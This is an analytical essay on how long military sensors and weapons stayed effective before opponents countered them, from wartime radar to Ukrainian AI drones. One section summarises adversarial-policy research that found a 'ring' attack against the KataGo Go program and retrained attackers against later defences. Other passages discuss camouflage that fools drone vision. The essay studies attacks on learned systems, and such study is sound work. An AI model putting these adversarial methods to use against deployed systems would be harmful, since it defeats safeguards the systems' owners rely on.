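The range for ASV Mark III is wider than the U-boat records alone suggest, because the Naval Submarine League's *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* dates the new German receiver to April 1944, two months after the better aerial arrived. *What It Takes to Win* (Stillion and Clark, 2015), a study from the Washington think tank CSBA, describes a later repair to the SA-2. Soviet engineers examined American jamming pods lost in 1968, and by 1972 they had given the missile a beacon on different frequencies, which the pods could not jam.

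The median time to defeat for the 15 defeated systems was about seven months, but few cases were close to it. Six systems lasted four months or less, and another six probably lasted about a year or more.

### Explaining or distributing?

Building and distribution seems to have been the usual bottleneck. It was the slowest stage for eight of the 15 defeated systems, while explaining was the slowest for two. The slowest stage is unclear for four others, and Y-Gerät was defeated too quickly for any stage to stand out.

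But opponents had already explained six of those eight systems before first use, so the measured times for those six include little explaining. Besides those six, opponents defeated eight systems that they had to explain during the fighting. For these eight, neither explaining nor distribution was clearly the usual bottleneck. Distribution was slowest for two (the magnetic and acoustic mines) and explaining for two (SN-2 and ASV Mark II). The two stages took about equally long for the guided bombs and ASV Mark III. Which stage was slower for X-Gerät depends on whether Jones or Price is right, and for Würzburg it depends on when in 1940 the count starts.

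The British radio navigation system Gee, which is not in the table, provides a separate check. It let bombers work out their position from the arrival times of signals from three ground stations. Bomber Command first used it on a large scale on 8 March 1942. Stillion and Clark, in *Succeeding in 21st Century Battle Network Competitions*, a set of slides based on the same research, count 82 days until the Germans identified its purpose and another 67 until they first jammed it. Gee became useless over Germany about 119 days after that, on 1 December. Spreading the jammers therefore took longer than identifying Gee's purpose or building the first jammer.

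Systems that opponents understood before first use tended to be defeated much sooner. Counting undefeated systems, the median time to defeat is about three months for the nine systems understood before use and 11 or 12 months for the ten understood later or never. Part of this gap arises because the time to defeat excludes work done before first use. Part may also arise because some systems, such as the acoustic torpedo, are easier to anticipate than others.

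### When an advantage saved time

Every advantage that helped one opponent failed to help another.

| Advantage | Where it shortened the time | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered equipment | SN-2: a fighter landed in Britain, and long chaff followed in about ten days | ASV Mark III: Germany recovered a closely related radar at the start but needed about a year |
| Signals intelligence | Guided bombs: search receivers found the control band | X-Gerät: listeners measured the tone wrongly |
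| Probing | SA-6 in 1982: drones led Syrian crews to switch on their radars | SA-2: a drone recorded its signals in February 1966, 22 months before beacon jamming took effect |
| Earlier knowledge | Y-Gerät: a jammer was ready at first use | SA-2: most fighters had no jammer eight years after its first parade |
| Quick production | Knickebein: hospital equipment became jammers within two months | Guided bombs: the first American jammers covered the wrong band |

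An advantage shortened the time to defeat when it supplied the one thing the opponent still lacked. The British already had long foil strips and needed only the frequency of the German SN-2 radar to jam it. The Germans, however, had captured a 10-centimetre radar but still had no receiver that could detect its signals.

Stillion and Clark argue that countermeasures appear sooner in air warfare than in submarine warfare because aircraft crash on enemy territory, where engineers can examine the wreckage and interrogators can question the crew. SN-2 fits this argument, since German night fighters fought mostly over Germany and the British therefore waited about nine months for a set to examine. Gee fits less well, because the Germans recovered an intact receiver within Gee's first month, despite the explosive charge meant to destroy it, but did not understand it until late May. The British had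 mislabelled Gee's cables, made its signals resemble radar pulses and invented a decoy system called Jay, which may have delayed the Germans.

Earlier knowledge can also disappear between wars. In 1950, American B-29 bombers began flying over Korea against radars left over from the Second World War. The US Air Force already owned jammers for these radars but did not refurbish and use them until mid-1952, though the defences had grown gradually and the need was less pressing at first. *Lessons Learned and Forgotten* (Henke, 2021) describes a similar pattern in the US Army, which rebuilt its electronic warfare units in wartime and then neglected them. After 1991 the Army largely gave up the equipment and training, until radio-controlled bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan made the gap obvious in 2006.

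Decisions to withhold a weapon or countermeasure usually lengthened the time to defeat. Britain's refusal to use chaff added up to 15 months to the Würzburg's useful life. The last part of that delay may not have been a choice, because according to Stillion and Clark, the British released chaff for use from 1 May 1943 but then needed several months to build up a stock. Germany gained less by holding back its pressure mine, because the Allies had already invented their own. A decision could also shorten the time to defeat, as when Churchill ordered the search for Knickebein to continue.

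### Counting from an earlier date

Starting the clock when a system enters service, or first appears in trials or in another war, changes the results drastically.

| System | Earlier starting date | Time from first use in the main table | Time from the earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knickebein | Trials over Britain, October 1939 | Up to 3 months | 10–13 months |
| X-Gerät | Warsaw, September 1939 | 4–20 months | 16–32 months |
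| SA-7 | Egypt, 1969 | 2–4 months | About 3 years |
| SA-2 | Moscow parade, 1957 | About 18 months | Over 9 years |
| JDAM | American use, 1999 | Up to 2 months | About 24 years |

The median for these five systems rises from about three months to about three years. Their order also changes, since JDAM has the shortest time when counting starts with its use in Ukraine and by far the longest when counting starts in 1999.

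The longer figures include years when the eventual opponent was not under attack, so the time from first combat use against that opponent is a better guide to how long a weapon will stay effective in a new war.

Even the date of first combat use can be ambiguous. The RAF tried Gee on a few bombers over Germany in August 1941 and lost one of the bombers on the fourth mission. It then stopped using Gee until March 1942, when it had enough receivers for about 30 per cent of its bombers. Gee therefore lasted almost a year before the first jamming if counted from the trials, or five months if counted from its return.

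### The systems that nobody defeated

A median time to defeat based only on defeated systems is too short because it leaves out the systems that had not been defeated. The last four rows of the main table show by how much.

The median time to defeat for the 15 defeated systems is about 7 months, the time for the guided bombs. Including the four undefeated systems raises the median to 12 months, the middle of the range for X-Gerät, if all four would have lasted more than a year. The median would be 9½ months, the time for SN-2, if someone had found a sweep for both pressure mines on the day their wars ended. The other two undefeated systems, the proximity fuze and the fibre-optic drone, had already lasted more than 12 months.

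| Systems included | Number | Median time to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Defeated systems only | 15 | 7 months |
| With the four undefeated systems | 19 | 9½–12 months |
| With Styx and the SA-6 as well | 21 | 7–12½ months |

The last range is wider because the times for Styx and the SA-6 are only upper limits.

The average changes even more when the undefeated systems are included. The 15 defeated systems lasted about 142 months in total, or 9½ months each. The undefeated systems add at least 71 months of use but no defeats. If every system ran the same risk of defeat in every month, the best estimate of the average would be the total of 213 months divided by 15 defeats, or about 14 months. The risk was surely not constant, but leaving out those 71 months would understate how long systems lasted.

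The sample is also narrow. Fourteen of the 21 systems come from the Second World War, and most of those from the contest between Germany and the Western Allies. There are also fewer than 21 independent observations, because the same Russian jammers disrupted Excalibur and JDAM-ER, and the same British organisation countered all three beams.

Famous cases are probably over-represented. A mine taken apart on a beach or radar blinded by foil dropped from bombers makes a good story, and the people involved wrote memoirs. Sensors that worked for years without incident, or that were too unimportant to counter, left historians less to describe. Secrecy may also hide successes on both sides, so the missing cases could raise or lower the median time to defeat.

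In most cases, several causes also acted at once. Stillion and Clark estimate that a British bomber crew's chance of completing a tour of 30 missions rose from about 20 to about 80 per cent between late 1943 and mid-1944. This implies that losses fell from about 5.2 to 0.7 per cent a mission (0.948³⁰ is about 0.2, and 0.993³⁰ about 0.8). They attribute the improvement mainly to British navigation aids and jamming. But by then Bomber Command was also attacking many nearer targets in France to prepare for the Normandy landings, and crews spent less time over defended territory on those raids.

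The date a system was defeated also doesn't show what resources the countermeasure required. By early 1944, about 250 British aircraft were supporting roughly 1,000 night bombers with jamming and other electronic measures. Those 250 aircraft, a fifth of the combined force, could have carried bombs instead.

### Do countermeasures come faster as a war goes on?

Stillion and Clark make the most detailed case that each side responds to the other faster and faster until one of them moves to a different technology, as the United States did when it built stealth aircraft. They studied submarines against their hunters and air attack against air defences, partly because enough figures survive to measure both. For each contest, they compared the dates of new equipment and tactics with results such as shipping losses or the survival of bomber crews. In the night-bombing war, the average time to a first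 countermeasure fell from almost three months early on to about 45 days by the beginning of 1944, though ten-centimetre radar was the exception to this trend.

The starting point for these averages is unclear. Stillion and Clark describe the interval once as starting when the opponent discovers a system and once as starting when the system is introduced. For SN-2, the British response took about ten days from the Woodbridge landing but nine or ten months from the radar's introduction. SN-2 is therefore strong evidence for or against acceleration, depending on which starting point is used.

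The averages also measure only the time to the first countermeasure, whether or not it worked. For Gee, that came almost four months before jamming made the system useless. Some quick responses late in the war needed little new equipment. By late October 1943, for example, the British were using modified commercial radio transmitters to broadcast false orders to German night fighters. A decline in the average may partly reflect more measures of this kind.

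Stillion and Clark based their history of the night-bombing war on a 1978 book by Alfred Price. They say British jammers first defeated X-Gerät on 19 November 1940 and covered southern England by mid-January. Price's later research in the German unit's reports makes that quick defeat doubtful.

The end of a war can make it look as if opponents defeated new systems faster as the war went on. Suppose a war lasts 60 months, and half of all new systems last 4 months before they are defeated and the other half last 16. Opponents have time to defeat all the systems introduced in month 10, after an average of 10 months. Of those introduced in month 50, they have time to defeat only the short-lived half, after 4 months. A historian who counts only defeated systems will find that their average life fell by 60 per cent, even though opponents got no faster at defeating them.

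Stillion and Clark acknowledge that some contests were never finished, and they describe the Allies in the Atlantic as "saved by the bell". Germany surrendered before the Allies had a good answer to the snorkel, a tube that U-boats used from 1944 to run their diesel engines while submerged. According to Naval Submarine League, the snorkel's radar echo was no more than a third of a surfaced submarine's. *ASW 7*, a chapter of American wartime operations research, reports that it was hard to see even in daylight.

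Later systems in the main table were not generally defeated faster. The median time to defeat is 6½ months for the seven systems first used between 1939 and 1941, and between 9½ and 12½ months for the seven first used between 1943 and 1945. The increase means little with so few cases, but Stillion and Clark's conclusion would predict a decrease.

The evidence that countermeasures came faster over time is stronger within a series of similar systems. Germany needed about 18 months to counter the first airborne radar used against U-boats and 11 to 14 months to counter the second. It had equipment at sea to detect the third within months of its introduction. By then the U-boat command had accepted that the Allies would keep changing wavelength, and it had receivers it could adapt. Stillion and Clark likewise found that systems that worked in a new way took longer to counter and that measures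 the opponent had anticipated took less time.

Operations researchers measured the air search for submarines in the Bay of Biscay by its sweep rate, the area an aircraft effectively searched in an hour. If aircraft make *C* sightings in *T* flying hours over an area *A* containing *N* submarines, the rate is *CA*/*NT*. For example, 10 sightings in 5,000 hours over 130,000 square miles containing 20 submarines give 13 square miles an hour. When either side introduced something new, the estimated rate changed at once, then began to turn against that side six or eight weeks later. It swung back and forth for many months, by less each time. An innovation could therefore meet a first reaction after six weeks and still take a year to be lastingly defeated.

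Other general studies contain fewer measurements. Kott (2018), in *Technological Surprise and Resilience in Military Systems*, uses earlier case studies to identify steps common to armed forces that recover from a surprise. They notice it quickly, limit the immediate damage, experiment to find a weakness and spread whatever works. These steps come mainly from successful or partly successful recoveries, so they do not show whether forces that failed took them too. Kott also says that an Israeli scientist rapidly developed a way to jam the SA-6 in October 1973, but gives no figures showing that it reduced losses.

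In one slow case that Kott describes, Soviet forces in Afghanistan took about 18 months to adapt to the American Stinger missile after guerrillas began using it against Soviet helicopters in 1986. Kott attributes much of the delay to junior officers' lack of initiative. The United States took as long to counter the SA-2, mainly because of money and mechanical failures.

Rona reasoned in *Weapon Systems and Information War* (1976) that a force should change its methods faster than the enemy can detect the change and react. An enemy that needs six months to respond has a working answer half the time if the system changes every 12 months, and never has one if it changes every five. More recent work also treats speed of adaptation as an advantage in its own right. Clark, Crone and Patt argue in *The Quick and the Dead*, a Hudson Institute report from March 2026, that equipment and tactics in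 Ukraine now change over weeks. They attribute much of the slowness of American forces to security reviews that add weeks, funding changes that add months and approvals that add years. These sources are not independent, because Bryan Clark also co-wrote the CSBA study and Dan Patt gave Congress the two-week estimate for new weapons in Ukraine.

Opponents can also save time by learning from each other. SCSP's *Adaptation War* (2025), a report from an American think tank, concludes that when one member of a new bloc of adversaries learns from the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, the others can too. In an early example, the Soviet Union redesigned the SA-2's beacon after North Vietnam's war exposed its weakness. But allies do not always share what they know. Germany, for example, failed to warn Japan about pressure mines.

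A large statistical study would need many more cases, including dull and unfinished ones. Correlates of War's *Arms Technology Data* covers every state from 1816 to 2023, but it records which states had which kinds of arms, so researchers would still have to find out when an opponent's countermeasure to each weapon began to work.

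## What the record implies for autonomous systems

The weapons and sensors compared so far followed rules that engineers wrote or commands that people sent. A drone that recognises trucks also follows a rule, but its software learned the rule from thousands of images, and even its makers may be unable to write it down. An opponent may find it harder to explain how such a drone works than how a magnetic mine works, but may still find the drone easy to fool.

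### Following a target and choosing one

In most of the "AI drones" in Ukraine, software steers only the final stretch of the flight, after a pilot has flown the drone towards a target and marked the target on a screen. Engineers call this terminal guidance. It means that jamming the radio link near the target no longer stops the attack. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes Underdog, a terminal guidance module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. Early versions could take control 400 metres from the target. By summer 2025, the fifth version could do so from 2,000 metres, and by the end of the year front-line units had received more than 50,000 modules.

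Target recognition goes further, because the software finds something that looks like a truck or tank without a pilot pointing to it. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that drones able to lock on to a moving target still needed people to tell one kind of target from another.

Wider autonomy would also include navigating to an area and choosing targets there. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) cites a Ukrainian ministry as saying that some long-range drones navigate by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images, then look for military equipment in their video. The founder of another Ukrainian company, X-Drone, told The New York Times that its software could find and hit a stationary target, such as an oil tank, without a pilot. But the newspaper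 knew of no drone that automated a whole mission. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also describes full autonomy as an aspiration, and Kostiuk and colleagues found that people still made the decisions to kill.

Both sides were working on machine vision by mid-2023. Ukrainian units received a drone called Bumblebee from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Bumblebee had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, according to a manufacturer's pamphlet cited by The New York Times. Trench Art, a site that covers the war, dates large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for medium-range ones.

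Most of the evidence about how well the software works comes from its makers and users. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that an unnamed Ukrainian official put the hit rate of manually flown drones at 30 to 50 per cent in 2024 and expected AI guidance to do better. A Ukrainian pilot told Reuters in November 2025 that a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent tank would have been impossible without AI guidance. But Ukrainian technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. These accounts can both be true, because a pilot's skill is useless once a jammer cuts the link to the drone. A fair test would compare guided and manual drones against similar targets under similar jamming, but no such results are public.

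### What changes at each stage

An opponent should notice an autonomous drone quickly, because it stays on course through jamming that should have stopped it and, being expendable, often leaves wreckage. The Independent's *Drone hunters in Ukraine find new sophisticated technology* reports that in June 2025, Ukrainian teams searching the debris of Russia's nightly attacks found a new type of drone with a camera and an AI computer. A force that launches thousands of drones also gives its opponent thousands of encounters to compare.

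Explaining the drone is harder, because the hardware shows only what the software could do.

| Drone | Combat use reported | Who examined one | What the examination left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee (from Schmidt's venture, used by Ukraine) | By spring 2025 | Russia | How well its software would work as it developed |
| V2U (Russian) | By June 2025 | Ukraine, June 2025 | Whether it really chooses targets |
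| Hornet (American-made, used by Ukraine) | By April 2026 | Russia, May 2026 | How its software works |
| Klyn (Russian) | By May 2026 | Ukraine, May 2026 | How well its software works |

The V2U is the clearest example. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reports Ukraine's claim that the drone searches for and selects targets by itself. The teardown found a Chinese minicomputer with a powerful Nvidia processor and only one satellite-navigation module, which suggests that the drone has another way to navigate. But Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* adds that it has a two-way mobile-phone link, so a person could have helped in some attacks. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says such a computer could feasibly recognise armoured vehicles if the Russians trained the software well.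 The teardown therefore shows that the drone has suitable hardware, but TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* notes that nobody outside Ukrainian intelligence has confirmed that the V2U is an AI weapon.

Russia had a similar problem with the Hornet drone. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russian engineers took one apart but did not obtain the software that makes it effective. Owners cannot count on captured systems keeping their software secret, however. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) reports that Russians have recovered the built-in software of two popular Ukrainian radio-control systems and worked hard to understand and use it.

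Opponents can also start building a countermeasure before they understand how a weapon works. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* describes how Russian bloggers began posting pictures of military trucks painted with zebra stripes in late May 2026. The Hornet had been attacking trucks for only a few months. The painters only had to guess that it had learned from pictures of ordinary trucks, and they could do that without access to its software.

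Todd Humphreys, a navigation specialist at the University of Texas, thinks the idea is sound. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), he explains that a striped truck no longer resembles the images the software was trained on. But he expects any one pattern to stop working soon, because the software's owner can retrain it on thousands of images of painted trucks. Nobody has published hit rates for striped and plain trucks, so the paint counts as a first countermeasure but not yet as an effective one. It may backfire when a pilot still has a video link, since a person can easily spot a zebra-striped truck.

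Older kinds of concealment may last longer, because retraining cannot reveal a gun hidden from the camera. According to CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, gun crews cover their weapons with netting, branches and logs, and often lower and bury the barrels between firings.

The biggest difference from the older cases is how each side distributes its changes. A pattern that fools one drone should fool every drone running the same software, but the Russians have to paint each truck. The drones' owner can send a corrected file to thousands of them, much faster than refitting minesweepers or bombers. The slow part is collecting suitable training images. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that pictures from high-flying reconnaissance drones may be useless for training low-flying attack drones, and that even the type of camera matters.

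### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

Experiments with the board game Go show how an opponent can search for a weakness in learned software. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing itself, is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While planning, it could use the copy's neural network, the learned part of KataGo, to find out what KataGo would do in any position. It began against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

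The attacker soon found a trick that made KataGo pass too early and lose on points. With it, the attacker won 99.9 per cent of games in which KataGo did not look ahead. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a simple rule about when it could pass, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

They trained a new attacker against this corrected version. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. Against KataGo without the passing rule, the attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. KataGo was examining about 4,096 positions per move in those games, which made it much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the attacker played so badly in general that human amateurs could beat it.

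Finding the ring attack took as much computing as one graphics processor does in 2,223 days, or about 14 per cent of the computing that had gone into KataGo. One hundred processors working perfectly in parallel would take about three weeks. Go players had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none had exploited the weakness.

Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1 per cent of games against another Go program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 per cent against a third, ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, learned the method and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. An opponent who cannot extract a drone's software might therefore find an attack that works on similar software and try it on the drone.

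KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually gave no warning of defeat. The estimate typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the opponent captured KataGo's ring of stones.

### What happened after the defences

From mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions that arise in the ring attack. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version. Wang and colleagues then retrained the attacker for another 1,155 processor-days, about half the original effort, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games.

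*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One trained KataGo for nine rounds against an attacker that was also learning. The other was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a type of network that may be better at relating distant parts of the board.

| Defence | Old attacker's win rate | Newly trained attacker's win rate |
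|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, May 2023 | 0% | 47% |
| More practice positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% |
| Further practice positions, May 2024 | – | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |
| ResTNet | 24%, down from 70% without it | Not tested |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the programs examined different numbers of positions per move. In the May 2024, nine-round and vision transformer tests, the defending program examined about 65,000 positions per move against the new attacker, which should have made it harder to beat. But every defence that faced a newly trained attacker still lost a large share of games, mostly to variations on the same ring attack. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that made the December 2023 version give away stones.

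The last row comes from *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which mixed two types of network in one program. In 720 games started from positions that already contained a ring, the existing attacker won about a third as often as it did against a conventional network. The work appeared at a conference the following year as *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). The result of this latest follow-up is promising, but the other defences also did well until someone trained an attacker against them.

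One of Tseng and colleagues' results favours the defender. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. An owner who has seen an attack may therefore be able to counter it much faster than the opponent found it.

Combat differs from these experiments in ways that could help either side. The Go attacker had a copy of the network that it could query freely and that never changed during the search. A Russian engineer with a Hornet but no software has neither advantage. Losing a game of Go also does no harm, whereas a failed test of camouflage may lead to the loss of a truck and its crew. A drone can miss because of wind or damage rather than paint, so the opponent has to repeat each test, much as it would against a device that responded at random. But the Go attacker could only make legal moves, while soldiers can use paint, smoke, netting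 or anything else that changes what a camera sees.

### When the owner can repair in time

This scenario shows how these advantages interact. Most of its times are guesses based on related cases, so it is not a forecast. A force introduces a drone that recognises trucks. The enemy recovers a drone, finds a weakness, tries a countermeasure and spreads it to enough trucks to matter. The drone's owner starts work on an update when the countermeasure first appears.

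| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 1 week | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | Drone wreckage turns up in nightly attacks; the Hornet was in use for some months before its reported capture |
| Analysis, up to the first countermeasure | 1 week | 6 weeks | 26 weeks | A good guess, such as paint, at one end; a long search without the software at the other |
| Countermeasure distribution | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 26 weeks | Thermal cameras took two to three months to spread in Ukraine; some equipment took longer |
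| Owner's update | 1 week | 8 weeks | 26 weeks | From a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim of weekly changes to a six-month average cycle |

The manufacturer's claim and the six-month average both come from Schwennesen and colleagues. The average covers Ukrainian innovation in general, so a software update alone should usually be faster.

If the owner never updates the drone, the time to defeat is the sum of the enemy's three steps. That gives 4 weeks in the fast case, 20 in the middle case and 64 in the slow case.

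When a system is updated, the result depends on whether the update arrives before the countermeasure spreads. If the countermeasure takes *D* weeks to spread after it first appears, and the update takes *U* weeks from the same date, the exploitation window is *U* − *D* weeks, or zero if the update arrives first.

| Countermeasure distribution | Update takes 1 week | Update takes 8 weeks | Update takes 26 weeks |
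|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | No window | 6 weeks | 24 weeks |
| 10 weeks | No window | No window | 16 weeks |
| 26 weeks | No window | No window | No window |

In the middle case, the owner finishes two weeks before the countermeasure would have taken effect. That margin disappears if the owner takes more than two weeks to notice the problem. A delay is quite likely, because an expendable drone does not come back for inspection and its software may report high confidence while it is failing, as KataGo did just before losing. U-boat crews made a similar mistake when they took a silent receiver as proof that no radar was present.

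The enemy keeps looking for weaknesses after the first repair. Suppose it needs *A* weeks to find each new one and does not need to capture another drone. If the update takes longer than distribution, a full cycle lasts *A* + *U* weeks, and the enemy has a working countermeasure for (*U* − *D*)/(*A* + *U*) of that time. The next table starts with an owner that is slow to update its drones and halves the times one by one.

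| Case | Analysis | Distribution | Update | Share of time the countermeasure works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow owner | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | 26 weeks | 50% |
| Faster analysis | 3 weeks | 10 weeks | 26 weeks | 55% |
| Faster distribution | 6 weeks | 5 weeks | 26 weeks | 66% |
| Faster update | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | 13 weeks | 16% |

Halving the update time has by far the largest effect. Halving the analysis time barely matters here, although people often expect learned software to be hard to defeat mainly because it is hard to understand.

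These figures assume that every update works, which the Go experiments give good reason to doubt. If only half of updates stop the countermeasure, and the owner has to start again after each failure, the average exploitation window grows from zero to seven weeks with 8-week updates and 10-week distribution. The most important assumption is therefore how soon the owner can get a *working* update onto the drones, which may take months even if the manufacturer releases new software every week.

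An owner could also follow Rona's advice to change methods faster than the enemy can react, which in the middle case would mean new software every four months. But routine changes may leave the weakness in place. The ring attack that beat KataGo's strongest version in 2022 also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through its training. The training in between made KataGo much better at Go but didn't teach it to protect a ring of stones.
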